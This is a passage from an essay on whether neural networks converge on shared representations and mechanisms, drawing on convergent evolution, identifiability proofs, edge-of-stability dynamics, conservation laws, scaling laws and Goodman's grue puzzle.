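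None of these trends comes from an intervention on size in Woodward's sense, because width and depth grow along with it in each family. Shi and colleagues ran controlled experiments on linear autoencoders, much simpler networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples upwards. This result has the form that a lawlike claim about convergence needs, because it specifies which feature of the training recipe makes the difference and which criterion the networks will meet. Its range is narrow, though, since several of the predictions failed in experiments with larger image networks.

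### Similar representations, different computations

Even if the distances between representations were the same in two networks, the networks might not perform the same computation. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. Two networks could also have identical activations in one layer but apply different weights to them, so that one adds two quantities and the other subtracts them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and vice versa.

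*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter definition of similarity, based on how well the input can be reconstructed from the representations. It proves that networks similar in this sense are also similar for any task whose answer the input determines. But this result concerns the information available in a layer, and a network may not use all of it.

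Usama and Chang found signs of such unused information. A simple classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models, slightly better than the 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's answers, depending on the test. Except in mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, which is the opposite of what you would expect if similarity reflected a shared grasp of reality.

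They also split each model's layers at the point where a classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about early processing, including induction heads, should carry over to other architectures, while findings about later reasoning probably won't. This is a reasonable guess, but CKA compares whole layers and can't detect a particular circuit. The untrained models' high scores are another reason for caution, since those models had no learned circuits to share.

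Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem about what representations refer to. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a system sees a dog and also when it sees a horse in poor light. Fodor pointed out that correlations alone don't determine whether the pattern represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents anything that is a dog or a badly lit horse. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the pattern, which similarity scores don't measure. A high score might help a researcher choose which layer of a new network to search for a known mechanism, but they would still have to intervene on the network's components to find out whether it is there.

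## Whether networks agree because of the world or because of how they are built

Two networks can agree in their representations or circuits for several reasons. The world may have a structure that any good predictor has to pick up. The networks may have learned from the same data, including its quirks. Or they may share an architecture, objective or optimiser that pushes them towards the same solution.

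The reason networks agree determines how widely any generalisation about them holds. Language models, for example, tend to represent the months of the year on a circle. If they do so because of how people write about months, models with a different architecture should still learn the circle, but models trained on different text might not. Biologists face a similar problem when unrelated species turn out alike, and some distinctions from their debate are useful here.

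### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. He was most interested in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal body plans appeared, along with many strange creatures that later died out. He argued that no biologist looking at those animals could have predicted which would survive. Later evolution had to build on the survivors, so a slightly different set would have led to a very different world, probably one without humans.

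Critics reply by pointing to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar forms. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers. On this view, parts of evolutionary history have already been rerun many times, and the results look repeatable. One critic, George McGhee, predicts that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa will have streamlined bodies like porpoises and sharks.

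Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, accept that convergence can serve as an experiment but argue that Gould's critics group together cases with very different causes. For example, *Anolis* lizards evolved a similar range of forms on separate Caribbean islands, but they all began with nearly the same developmental machinery, which may have made some forms easy to evolve and others hard. Gould expected this sort of repetition because he thought that inherited ways of developing channel evolution, and that they could easily have been different. Such cases, which Powell and Mariscal call "Gouldian repetitions", do not refute Gould's theory and may even support it.

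The number of repetitions is therefore a poor guide. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and mimicry of ants more than 70 times. These traits could not have evolved without beetles and ants, which may themselves be accidents of history.

Eyes are a much better case against Gould. Camera-type eyes, which have a lens, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs and several other groups through different developmental pathways, and the laws of optics are the same everywhere. Powell and Mariscal treat these eyes as largely independent even though animals with eyes share a gene, Pax-6, that triggers eye growth, because experiments show that the gene isn't responsible for the eye's particular structure. A shared ingredient counts against independence only if it causes the feature that recurs.

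They rate cases by independence, specificity and scope. Independence is high when the lineages share little of the machinery that produces the trait. Specificity is how detailed the repeated trait is, and scope is how widespread the conditions for it are. A streamlined body has wide scope but low specificity, so Gould could accept McGhee's prediction without conceding much.

An outcome can score high on all three scales and still be uncommon. The vast majority of lineages with simple eyespots, roughly 70 of them, never evolved a distinct lens. But Gould claimed that many important outcomes would not recur in thousands of replays, and a handful of independent cases is enough to cast doubt on that.

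### Which networks are distant relatives

Networks that differ only in their random seed are like the lizards. They share everything that might steer training towards a particular mechanism, so however many of them agree, their agreement can't show which of the things they share is responsible. Agreement between a transformer and a network without attention heads is more like the similarity between human and octopus eyes, which evolved separately, because shared attention heads can't explain it.

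Distance is an imperfect guide to independence in both fields. Distantly related animals can evolve the same trait because they share ancient genes, and networks with very different architectures can share a dataset, an optimiser and a tokeniser. As with Pax-6, researchers have to test whether changing what the networks share changes the mechanism they learn.

To find out why networks agree, researchers can repeat a training run with one factor changed. This gives them a large advantage over biologists, who can run small-scale experiments with microbes but can't restart the history of life.

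Existing networks make poor natural experiments. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, but laboratories copy each other's designs and use overlapping collections of text, so nearly all large language models are similar in design and training data. Huh and colleagues, who attribute convergence to a shared reality, also describe AI systems as increasingly homogeneous in architecture. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have increasingly appeared as the field has converged on best practices. Better methods may be revealing regularities that hold generally, or the shared methods may be creating them. The experiments that could separate these possibilities mostly use small models because of cost.

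### Changing the architecture

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of about the same size. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state, whereas Pythia's attention heads can look back at every earlier position. Both models learned from the same dataset and split text into the same tokens.

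The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with its own over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of the features had a match above 0.95. For comparison, a Pythia model with a different seed scored 0.76, and a second set of autoencoders trained on the *same* Pythia model scored 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, such as about a third of the way through each model.

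The comparison slightly overstates Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so offered twice as many candidates for each match. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single token, and two models that receive the same tokens would almost certainly share some of those. Even so, the result is evidence that the transformer architecture is not the main source of the agreement between Pythia models. The agreement could still come from their shared text, tokeniser and objective.

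*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports weaker evidence of agreement between Mamba and a transformer. Their activation similarity was 0.78, but their functional similarity was 0.23, and only 5% of features transferred from one architecture to the other. Both studies could be right if features that respond to the same text play different roles in the two architectures.

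To examine those roles, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks of seven architectures on the same task. A network receives pairs such as A 2, C 3, F 9, D 1, followed by one of the letters again, say C, and must output 3. The letters are called keys and the numbers values. A network can solve this by induction, recording each key at the position of its value and looking up the key later, or by retrieving the answer directly at the final position.

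To find out which method a network used, the researchers corrupted the relevant key, which made the answer wrong. They then restored the original activations at one position between the network's two layers. If restoring them at the value's position brought back the correct answer, the network had stored the key there.

By this test, the transformers used induction, and so did Based, an architecture that combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute. At their best, both gave the correct answer a probability of about 99% or more. Mamba reached 90%, but its correct answers recovered after restoring the final position and not after restoring the value's position, which pointed to direct retrieval.

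After looking inside Mamba's layers, Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform a kind of induction, though with different parts and in a different place. Each layer contains a short convolution, which mixes every token with the few tokens before it. In nearly all the Mamba networks that learned the task, the convolution moved information about the key to the position just after the value, and the state then handled the retrieval. Wang and colleagues had found the same one-position delay in the Mamba trained on ordinary text, and they don't know why it occurs.

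They also shortened the convolution until it covered only the current token, and Mamba failed the task. They then tried a harder task, in which keys and values need not be next to each other. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, and it now stored the key at the value's position, as a transformer does.

So the general pattern of associating two items and then retrieving one of them recurs in architectures that are only distantly related, which suggests that the task favours it. The components and positions involved depend on both the architecture and the task. Even the general pattern has a limited range, because two of the seven architectures barely learned the first task. DeltaNet also appeared to retrieve directly, but the researchers didn't look inside its layers, so it may or may not work like Mamba.

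### Changing the objective or the data

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to models trained separately on the same set of small photographs. The models produced nearly identical pictures, even when one was a transformer and the other a U-Net, a different architecture based on convolutions. For any two of the seven models they compared, at least 70% of the pairs of pictures were similar enough to count as copies under a copy-detection test. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports the same consistency in versions of Stable Diffusion, a much larger model that makes pictures from text.

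The objective probably explains this. In training, the network receives a noisy picture and in effect has to guess the clean one. The best guess is the average of all the clean pictures, weighted by how likely each was to have produced the noisy one. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, and the training set contains one black picture (0) and one white picture (1). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noisy pixel is 0.8, the best guess is 0.77. This calculation doesn't depend on the architecture, so any two networks that reach the optimum will make the same guess at every step and end with the same picture.

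When the training set was small, the networks came close to this calculated optimum, but they could only reproduce their training pictures. With a large enough training set, they produced new pictures and still agreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the distribution that the training pictures came from.

Two other kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, didn't produce matching pictures from the same noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the distribution properly. Another possible reason is that the training objectives for these models usually don't specify which noise should produce which picture, so even two perfect generators could pair them differently. On either explanation, agreement across architectures depended on the training method.

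The agreement also weakened when the researchers used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of pictures. U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but agreement between the two groups dropped considerably. One of the researchers' conjectures is that this task gives the networks inputs unlike any they were trained on. The training objective doesn't directly constrain what a network does with such inputs, so its architecture can make a difference. Even a U-Net and a transformer that produce matching pictures may have different mechanisms, because they could compute the same average in different ways.

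Scientific models show a similar dependence on training data. According to Envisioning's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins in December 2025. The better models had similar representations of data that resembled their training data. On very different data, most models produced representations that contained little information. If the models agreed because their representations captured the same physical reality, you would expect more of that agreement to persist on unfamiliar molecules.

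### When the objective has many best solutions

Zhang and colleagues compare their result to identifiability. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which networks must agree, apart from harmless differences such as rotations. The networks have to learn from the same distribution, be able to express the best solution, and find it.

A theorem about a network's output usually does not determine its hidden layers. For example, rescaling one coordinate of a hidden layer changes the distances between items but not the output, as long as the next layer compensates. The objective therefore gives us no reason to expect two networks to end up with the same distances.

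Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that the optimiser can supply the reason. They consider networks of the form

f(x) = B Wₙ … W₂ W₁ A x

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to Wₙ, while the fixed matrices A and B stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can have different depths, widths and fixed matrices. They can also receive different views of the same data, much as a photograph and its caption are views of one scene. The theorem states that every hidden layer of one network will match every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of overall scale. The main steps are as follows:

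1. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. Earlier work showed that this has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty to the objective, equal to the learning rate times the average squared length of the gradient for a single example.
2. Many settings of the weights minimise the original objective equally well. Among these, the penalty favours the ones with the smallest gradients.
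3. Stretching one layer and shrinking the next makes the gradients smaller in one layer and larger in the other. Exactly one amount of stretching minimises the total.
4. At that minimum, the gradients of neighbouring layers balance, and applying this condition throughout the network determines each layer's representation.

The theorem holds for any fixed matrices and views, so the shared representation can depend only on what the two networks have in common, the underlying data and the target. The data determine what the networks agree on, but they would not agree at all without the optimiser, because almost all solutions that fit the data equally well disagree with each other. The proof uses none of the three causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues suggested.

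The result depends on strict assumptions. The network and the target must be linear, apart from noise that doesn't depend on the input. The two views must contain exactly the same information, which captions and photographs don't. Training must reach a global minimum with an extremely small learning rate. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break the result.

Weight decay also prevents this agreement, according to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which first stated the theorem. This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders, which agreed with each other only when trained with weight decay. But networks with identical set-ups could agree with each other under weight decay and still differ from networks with other fixed matrices. The proof therefore shows that an optimiser can cause convergence, but not that it does so in large models.

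### Deriving a representation from the data

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle of months by the statistics of text. They found that how strongly two months are associated in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January is associated with March about as strongly as June is with August. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the association almost unchanged.

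Their proof concerns word embedding models, simple networks that learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ for how often words i and j occur together. These models learn the main patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

This is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance. When the entries depend only on the distance between two words around a cycle, the main patterns in the table have to be waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for a month is proportional to

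(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The first two coordinates trace out a circle. In real text, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the later waves become steadily weaker and only add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so a similar derivation predicts a rippled open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in both word embeddings and large language models, despite their very different architectures.

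They then removed from the data every sentence in which two months occur together. The circle remained as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words, presumably including "snow", also vary with the time of year, and each month's association with those words is enough to place it on the circle. A researcher who looked only at sentences that mention two months would have identified the wrong cause.

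This derivation comes close to what a lawlike generalisation about representations should provide. It identifies the property of the data that the circle depends on, and it implies that the circle would not form if the whole vocabulary lacked it. But the derivation is exact only for word embedding models and evenly spaced words. It also predicts only the representation, not the mechanism a model uses to compute. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds months in base 10.

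### Does the world favour certain concepts?

Both the physical world and human convention shape the statistics of text. Text about the seasons is cyclical because the Earth goes round the Sun, but people decided to divide the year into twelve months. To predict which representations would appear in a network trained on something other than human text, you would need to know how much each kind of cause contributes.

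The researcher John Wentworth attributes much of the agreement between networks to the world. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as *An Ontology of Representations* describes it, holds that a small amount of information can summarise most of what matters for predicting the physical world, that these summaries correspond to human concepts, and that a wide variety of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

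Wentworth makes this precise with the idea of a natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions. Once you know it, the parts of a system are approximately independent of each other, and you can work it out from any single part. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is an example. You can measure it with a thermometer in any corner, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one corner gives you almost no more information about those in another. Wentworth's main theorem shows that natural latents can be translated between minds that model the same data differently.

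*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the world generally contains variables that meet the conditions. It attributes convergence to similar training data and a shared bias towards simple, smooth solutions. Most large datasets are overlapping samples of the human internet, where people decide what to photograph and write about, and cameras record the light that human eyes can see. A network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might form representations that match none of our everyday concepts.

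A defender of the hypothesis could reply that networks would converge if they all learned from sufficiently varied data. The essay answers that people built all the instruments that collect those data. It also argues that physics uses different theories at different scales, and that these theories don't combine neatly into one.

The essay is right that the agreement between image and language models can't settle the matter, since both learn from human records. But photographs of cats are still evidence about cats. They look alike because the animals do, even if human choices can explain why a dataset contains so many of them. A reader commenting on the essay similarly argues that attributing everything to shared data understates how much structure in the world constrains what a network learns.

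*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes an intermediate position, that minds converge to the extent that they share physics, scale, senses and data. Aliens subject to our physics would discover arithmetic and geometry. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have categories such as liquids, containers and obstacles. They would need to study people, or learn from human data, to form the concepts of chairs, money and promises. In Powell and Mariscal's terms, these concepts differ in scope.

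This position is easier to test than the other two. Researchers could train one network on sonar recordings from an automatic vehicle and another on ordinary photographs, using different architectures and optimisers, and look for shared features. A shared feature for obstacles would be good evidence that the world leads networks to learn that concept, since the networks would have little else in common. If they shared no features, the cause might be the change of sensor or the lack of human selection in the sonar data. Photographs taken automatically at random places and times would help separate the two, because they would keep the camera but remove most of the human choice about what to record.

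## Quantitative laws of training, and whether mechanisms have any like them

Researchers have found several numerical regularities in training that they call laws, and some hold for many architectures and datasets. If there are laws about learned mechanisms, they might resemble these laws of training or even follow from them.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can settle only where the objective isn't too sharply curved. Take a single weight whose distance from its best value is x, and suppose the objective is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one update with learning rate η changes the error from x to

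x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so λ has to be below 2/η. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200. With a curvature of 150 the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it each time. If the curvature is 250, the factor is −1.5 and each overshoot is bigger than the last.

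A real network's objective has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these is its sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness in networks trained full-batch, with every update using the whole dataset. Sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, a process they call progressive sharpening. It then stayed at or just above 2/η while the objective continued to fall unevenly. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit of 300. The regularity is therefore invariant under this intervention, as Woodward requires.

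*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains the plateau by describing the weights as moving along a valley. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights bounce between the valley's walls with growing force. The curvature changes along the valley, and the bouncing pushes the weights towards wider, flatter parts. The sharpness then drops below 2/η and the bouncing dies down. Equations based on this idea closely predicted the smoothed path of training in realistic networks.

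But the same paper calls progressive sharpening "theoretically unexplained", and there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. Proofs cover simple cases, such as deep linear networks and the tiny classifier in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026). In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), sharpness rises on average if the starting weights are small enough and falls if they are large.

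Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a small image network with ten optimisers over a wide range of learning rates. After they corrected for how much each optimiser amplifies a steady gradient, the curves of sharpness against learning rate almost coincided until they neared the edge. The shape of the curves differed between the three architectures tested. The rise in sharpness therefore seems to depend on the network and its task, while the optimiser determines where it stops. At low learning rates, sharpness fell instead of rising. All these results come from one dataset.

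There are other exceptions. Wide networks and easy tasks produce less sharpening. Most practical training also uses small random batches, and the sharpness then settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap as

ηβσ²/4α

where σ² is the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β is the strength of the push back towards flatter regions. The gap disappears when the batch is the whole dataset. A formula like this is much better than a hedge, because it specifies when the simple law will fail and by how much.

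### What a symmetry conserves

A second kind of law comes from the symmetries of the weights. Take a network with two weights that computes w₁w₂x. If you double one weight and halve the other, the output stays the same. Train it on one example, with input 1 and target 35, using the objective ½(w₁w₂ − 35)², and write r for the error w₁w₂ − 35. Gradient flow is an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights change at the rates

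dw₁/dt = −rw₂ and dw₂/dt = −rw₁

The quantity w₁² − w₂² then changes at the rate

2w₁(−rw₂) − 2w₂(−rw₁) = 0

so it stays constant throughout training. Infinitely many pairs of weights multiply to 35. But if the weights start at 5 and 1, the conserved quantity is 25 − 1 = 24, and training ends at 7 and 5, because 49 − 25 is also 24. If they start at 1 and 5, training ends at 5 and 7. The conservation law is the same for every seed, but the seed sets the conserved value, and therefore which solution the network reaches.

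Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues derived laws of this kind for several common components in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). If adding the same number to every weight in a group doesn't change the objective, the sum of those weights is conserved. If multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it, the sum of their squares is conserved.

Real training takes finite steps, which break these laws slightly. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the first step takes the weights from 5 and 1 to 5.3 and 2.5, and the conserved quantity falls from 24 to 21.84. Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for how the learning rate and weight decay should change such quantities, and confirmed them on a large image-recognition network.

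This connection resembles Noether's theorem in physics, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. In networks, though, symmetries and conserved quantities don't always match one to one. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the example of a two-layer linear network with four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, because the symmetry that rotates the hidden layer adds no new one. They also prove that independent conserved quantities always come with independent symmetries, which bears on a question that Zhao and colleagues left open in their survey of symmetries.

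### Law or theorem?

The conservation of w₁² − w₂² follows by algebra from the architecture and the update rule. Beatty would count it as mathematics, and the usual conditions for a law of nature exclude logical truths. No experiment could refute it. If the quantity changed more than the formulas allow, we would suspect a bug in the code or an assumption the run didn't meet.

Physicists also derive conservation laws from equations of motion, and still call them laws. But they had to discover those equations by experiment and could be wrong about them, whereas engineers wrote the update rule used in training. So the only empirical part of a conservation law of training is the claim that real runs come close enough to its assumptions. The edge of stability has a larger empirical part. The limit of 2/η is a theorem about quadratic objectives, but experiments showed that networks climb to this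 limit and stay there, and that result could have been different.

Being provable isn't enough to make something a law, because every detail of a fully specified run can also be proved by writing out the whole run. The conservation result is different because it needs few premises and holds for any dataset and any seed. Although it is a theorem, it serves as a law because it implies what would happen in networks that nobody has trained. For that purpose, a theorem with short, general premises is better than an empirical law, because it can't have undiscovered exceptions.

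### Scaling laws

The best-known laws of deep learning describe the test loss, which measures how badly a network predicts data it wasn't trained on. For a network trained on D tokens of text, a common formula is

loss = E + B/Dᵃ

where E is the loss that more data can't remove, and researchers fit E, B and the exponent a to their results. If a is 0.1, halving the part of the loss above E takes about a thousand times as much data. Similar formulas relate the loss to the size of the network and the amount of computation. Laboratories use them to plan expensive training runs.

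A popular argument is that the exponents depend on the data, not the network. Text contains a few common patterns and a huge number of rare ones. Networks learn the common patterns first, so each further improvement requires more resources. Any network flexible enough to learn the patterns should then improve at much the same rate.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this idea into a calculation:

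1. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls with distance, in proportion to 1/nᵝ.
2. With P tokens of training text, random error in measuring these correlations is proportional to 1/√P. A network can't learn to use tokens so far back that the error hides the correlation, which limits it to a distance proportional to P^(1/2β).
3. Knowing the previous n tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one. The uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to 1/nᵞ.
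4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an exponent of γ/2β for the loss.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.3. A hundred times as much text makes the random error ten times smaller, so the network can use tokens ten times further back, and the removable part of the loss halves.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents agreed well with the loss of two kinds of transformer, without being adjusted to fit the results. But the derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within its range. The researchers expect shallow networks to break this assumption, so the data determine the exponent only if the architecture is suitable.

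Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, challenge the common idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks between 8,000 randomly connected points, and the loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. When they trained networks on increasingly simplified imitations of English, the exponent for network size changed steadily but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. That stability is hard to reconcile with the view that the statistics of text set the data exponent, although the two studies used different texts and methods. Methods matter because leaving out the constant E can make an exponent look less than half its real size.

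Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet predict the exponents of scaling laws across realistic settings, and that these exponents may depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data. A scaling law fitted to one family of networks is therefore a hedged law for that family, and researchers know mainly from experience the range over which it holds.

Even a perfect scaling law would not describe what the network has learned. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that loss falls as a power law from the claim that new abilities emerge as loss falls. You can test the first by training a larger network. They argue that nobody can falsify the second as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

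### Neural collapse

Neural collapse comes closer to a law about the inside of a network. By the end of training, the last hidden layer of a network that classifies pictures tends to give all pictures of one class nearly the same activations, and the class averages end up equally far apart. The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron.

According to Simon and colleagues, later work explained that this arrangement minimises the objective when training uses cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, with a little weight decay. So researchers know some conditions under which to expect it. The arrangement is also possible only in a layer with enough dimensions, because C equally distant points need at least C − 1. A language model that chooses between 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, far more than its layers usually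 have.

Neural collapse is general partly because it leaves out everything that would distinguish one mechanism from another, so we can learn little about mechanisms from it. A network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass in the background could both end up with the same triangle. The triangle also puts cats as far from dogs as from lorries, so it doesn't show which classes are alike.

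### A physics of deep learning

Simon and colleagues see these regularities as the start of a theory they call learning mechanics. They observe that the most lawful quantities in deep learning are usually "aggregate, macroscopic statistics" over many weights and examples. For example, the loss averages over examples, and the sharpness summarises all the weights. They compare this to the physics of gases, where the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules.

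They think learning mechanics will be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. They hope that a theory of training will explain why mechanisms form, as evolution explains why organisms have the parts they do. It could also show when common assumptions hold, such as that networks represent features as directions.

They answer several objections. One is that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that theorists have only recently had phenomena as rich as those in large modern networks to explain, and that other sciences also took decades. Another is that language models are far too complicated. They reply that partial theories are already useful. For example, engineers can now use theory to choose a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one. A third objection is that we need a theory of data,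 not of networks. They think we need both, which fits what Cagnetta and colleagues found.

Simon and colleagues admit that most aggregate quantities don't follow any simple law, as far as anyone can tell. Researchers remember the ones that do, so a list of successes is weak evidence that the next quantity will follow one. The theory may also fit interpretability badly at first, because its proponents expect it to break down for many small or specially built networks, which include most of the networks whose mechanisms researchers understand best.

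### Are mechanisms only particular outcomes?

You could conclude that deep learning has laws only about aggregates, and that mechanisms, like the positions of individual molecules, don't follow such laws. The experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues seem to support this, since the training loss didn't indicate which grammatical rule a network had learned.

But a molecule is more comparable to a single weight than to an attention head, which contains thousands of weights or more and acts on every text the model reads. A head is more like a convection cell, one of the rolling loops that form in a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. Physicists can calculate how much heating the cells need to form and roughly how wide they will be, but which way a cell turns depends on tiny disturbances. Similarly, previous-token heads formed at about the same point in training in all of Trott's Pythia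 runs, but their positions varied.

The proportion of random seeds that produce a given mechanism is also an aggregate. If a training recipe produces the main-clause rule in 70% of runs, that proportion is a statistical fact about a mechanism, and could be as lawful as the loss. So even if all the laws of deep learning concern aggregates, some of them could be about mechanisms.

### From laws of training to laws about mechanisms

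A more ambitious position is that laws of training will imply conditional laws about which mechanisms form. Some examples already exist in simple networks. Simon and colleagues describe a classic result that deep linear networks, given suitable starting weights, learn the strongest relationships between input and output first and the weaker ones later. They also report an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three, and the scale of its output determined whether it learned the smaller network's features. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three units. When its output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

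The edge of stability can also rule solutions out. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a solution is w₁² + w₂². At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, so the solution with weights 7 and 5 is stable, with a sharpness of 74. The weights 35 and 1 compute the same function, but their sharpness is 1,226, so training can't settle on them, though it can still reach the function with other weights. Every pair of weights whose product is 35 has a sharpness of at least 70. At η = 0.03 the limit is about 67, so training can't settle on any of these pairs, and the function itself is ruled out.

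To do the same for an induction circuit, you would need to know the lowest sharpness of any network that contains one. Nobody has calculated this for a realistic model. You would also need to define the circuit in terms of weights or activations, but Simon and colleagues list even a formal definition of features as an open problem.

The second position is therefore right about some small networks and unproven for large ones. The point in training at which previous-token heads form would make a good test. If a theory of training predicted how that point depends on the number of updates and on the amount of text, researchers could check the prediction by halving the batch size.

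## What present regularities tell us about the insides of future systems

No theory of training yet predicts which mechanisms a large language model will contain. Expectations about future models therefore rest mostly on networks that researchers have already examined, and any set of networks fits more than one pattern.

### Green, grue and a matching puzzle about networks

Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, *grue*. With the start of 2030 as the cutoff, an object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before 2030 is blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its past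 instances are a reason to expect it in new cases. Clearly "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but it is hard to explain why.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition contains a date, since which definitions contain a date depends on which words you start with. Let *bleen* mean "examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined by then and green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined by then and bleen".

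We can call a network *inductish* if it finishes training before 2027 and has induction heads, or finishes in 2027 or later and has none. Every transformer in which researchers have found induction heads so far is also inductish. Generalising from these cases, we could predict that a transformer that finishes training in 2027 will have induction heads, or that it will be inductish and so have none.

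Goodman's own solution was to project predicates that people have often projected successfully before. That works for "green", but "induction head" dates only from 2021. Frank Jackson's 1975 answer is more useful here. He argued that we can't project a property from old cases to new ones if the old cases would have lacked it without some feature that the new ones don't share. A green emerald that has been examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so it would not have been grue. Similarly, if you repeated a 2026 training run in 2027 with the same recipe and seed, you would get the same weights, induction heads included, so the network would not be inductish. We can dismiss "inductish" because we know that the update rule used in training doesn't depend on the date.

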